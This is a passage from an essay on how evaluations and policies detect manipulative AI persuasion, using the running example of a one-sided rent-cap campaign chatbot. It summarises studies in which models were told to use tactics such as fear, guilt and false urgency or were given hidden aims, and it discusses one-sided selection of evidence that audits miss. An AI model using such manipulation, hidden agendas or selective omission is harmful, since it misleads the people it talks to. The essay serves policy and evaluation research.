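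An older OpenAI announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, comes closest to a rule against one-sidedness. In it, OpenAI asks models to avoid "steering users with an agenda". This should protect someone who asks ChatGPT whether rent caps work, but may not protect someone talking to the campaign's chatbot, because OpenAI also says that developers and users can override most of the Spec's guidelines.

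### Counting manipulative tactics

The most obvious thing for evaluators to measure is how often a model uses known manipulative tactics. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated a belief about a policy, an investment or a food supplement before and after either talking to the model for at least five turns or turning over information cards. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

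For the policy conversations, an AI judge looked for eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other groups
- making people doubt their environment
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

At least one of them appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when it didn't.

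The rent conversation as described contains none of the eight and would score 0%. A judge might read the eviction figures as an appeal to fear, and one such reply out of six would raise the score to 17%, about twice the rate of the model that was not instructed to manipulate. But the judge would be flagging the tone of that reply and would still miss the number of claims and the omission of landlords.

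The researchers also found that on three of the four measures in the policy studies, both versions of the AI influenced people more than the cards did, with no detectable difference between the two versions. The extra manipulation therefore added little or nothing on those measures. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while maligning others and creating doubt about the environment were associated with more.

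The cards were one-sided too, as each participant in the policy control group saw six arguments for the same side. This design is sensible for isolating what a conversation adds, but any effect of selective evidence common to both groups cancels out. The AI may also have outperformed the cards partly because it supplied more arguments, but the comparison can't show whether this contributed.

### Comparing chatbots with citizens' deliberation

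Another approach is to ask whether a chatbot shifts people's views in the same direction as a fair process would. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as that process. In these polls, a random sample of citizens state their views, read balanced briefing material, discuss the issue in small groups, question competing experts, and then state their views again.

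The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls, on subjects such as tax, energy, voting and the behaviour of chatbots. They had 4,088 US adults each talk to one of six AI models, either about one of these topics or, in the control group, about travel. They did not tell the models to persuade anyone. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points out of 10 on the political questions and 1.30 on the questions about chatbots. The average change on each proposal tended to go in the same direction as in the earlier polls. The control group did not show this pattern.

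The chatbots did not reproduce every effect of deliberation. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but not after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than political opponents to tell users what they want to hear, but did not test this.

The results are encouraging about how these models behave by default, but they are much weaker evidence about a chatbot that a campaign has told to argue one side. Suppose that a deliberative poll on rent caps made people more favourable to them. The tenants' chatbot would match the poll and the landlords' chatbot would not, even if both made just as many true claims and left out just as much. A model that argued equally often for both sides of every issue would agree with the polls about half the time, whatever methods it used.

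The comparison also doesn't measure how far people move. If a chatbot shifted average opinion exactly five times as far as it moved in the polls on every question, the correlation between the two sets of changes would still be perfect. We should expect this kind of overshooting when a persuader who happens to be on the right side uses selective evidence. Hewitt and colleagues caution that similar results needn't come from similar mechanisms, and they advise against training models to score well on the benchmark.

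### Measuring the effect on beliefs

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing manipulation detectors identify the conversations that change people's minds. They had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conditions the model had a hidden aim, which could be harmful or benign. They then scored the transcripts on nine measures from four earlier frameworks. Eight had no detectable relationship with how much people's beliefs changed. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14.

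Language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict the change in belief directly, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. Their predictions were still off by an average of 14 to 17 points out of 100. Shen and colleagues conclude that safety work should move from detecting tactics towards auditing the effect on beliefs.

An audit like this would detect the rent conversation, since a 12-point shift is large, but it would also detect a very good teacher. Releasing an accurate system for predicting belief change from a transcript would also be dangerous, because campaigns could use it to choose their messages, much as a reward model picked replies in the 2025 persuasion experiments.

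The table sets out how each approach would handle the rent conversation.

| Rule or test | What it looks at | Does it cover volume or one-sidedness? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions by El-Sayed and colleagues | Means and likely effect on decision-making | Only if they exploit a heuristic or misrepresent the evidence | Rational persuasion, perhaps manipulation too |
| 2023 draft of the EU ban | Means, effect and harm | Not explicitly | Allowed |
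| Google's capability level | A model's effect and severe harm | No | Far below the threshold |
| OpenAI's 2025 prohibition | Means and scale of use | "Scaled" use, but not claims per conversation | Depends on what counts as manipulation |
| Count of eight tactics | Means | No | Not flagged, unless for tone |
| *DeliberationBench* | Direction of average effect | No | Depends on which side the poll favours |
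| Audit of belief change | Size of effect | No | Flagged, along with good teaching |

None of these would reliably detect the missing landlord figures, the most questionable thing about the conversation, but an experiment could. One group would get 37 true claims supporting the cap, and another would get 37 true claims chosen to reflect the evidence as a whole. Suppose the first group ended at 58 on the attitude scale, the second at 48 and a control group at 46. Selection would then account for ten of the chatbot's 12 points. If the second group ended at 56 instead, selection would account for only two, and the campaign could fairly say that it had mostly told people what the evidence shows.

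Someone would have to decide what goes on the balanced list. Organisers of deliberative polls already make such choices when they prepare briefing material, although Hewitt and colleagues concede that nobody can make them from a completely neutral position.

### Practical remedies

The evidence on remedies is mostly indirect, because it comes from experiments that researchers designed for other purposes.

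**Shorter or slower messages.** Holding an AI to a debater's pace and message length reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 percentage points, but roughly halving the length of replies made no detectable difference in the conspiracy experiments. A limit would probably have to be strict to matter, and the AI could still select only favourable findings. In the earlier example with 94 findings, a recipient who takes 12 favourable ones at face value becomes 90% confident that the cap would help, compared with 99.9% after 37. All the evidence together supports only 2.5% confidence. Strict limits would also frustrate people who want detail, so brevity makes more sense as a default that the recipient can change.

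Telling people at the start that an AI aims to persuade them gives them fair warning, whether or not it makes the AI less persuasive. But transparency rules are weakest for products built by outside developers, which are the ones campaigns would use. In its 2025 Spec, OpenAI promised transparency about the important rules behind its models' behaviour in its own consumer products, while it only encouraged outside developers to do the same.

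**The strongest contrary fact.** In the example with 94 findings, giving the recipient one contrary fact barely changed their confidence, while stating the balance of evidence changed it far more. The deliberative polls also give some reason to prefer a real opponent, because the partisan gap narrowed when people talked to each other but not when they talked to chatbots that had no instructions to take a side.

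**Sources that people can check.** Few recipients will open 37 links in 14 minutes, so links mainly help journalists, opponents and auditors. If six of the 37 claims are false, which is close to the average error rate in the 2025 experiments, an auditor who checks five at random has a 61% chance of finding at least one false claim. If only one is false, the chance falls to 14%, though an auditor who checked many conversations would soon identify a careless chatbot. Auditors can't detect omissions by checking the claims a chatbot made, however many they check.

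**Limits on training for persuasion.** A ban on training models to persuade would have a limited effect, because people could still prompt models to use facts and evidence. That prompt made a model 2.26 points more persuasive than a basic prompt did, about the same gain that open models got from a reward model. The ban would also be hard to enforce against people who modify open models on their own computers. A narrower rule might work better, allowing developers to reward replies for changing beliefs only if they also penalise false claims and serious omissions.

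Requiring accuracy has the best experimental support, because the truth-only instruction made a chatbot much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but hardly worse at debunking them. This is a strong reason to require accuracy where the facts mostly support one side. But all 37 claims in the rent conversation are true, so the rule wouldn't require the campaign group to change any of it.
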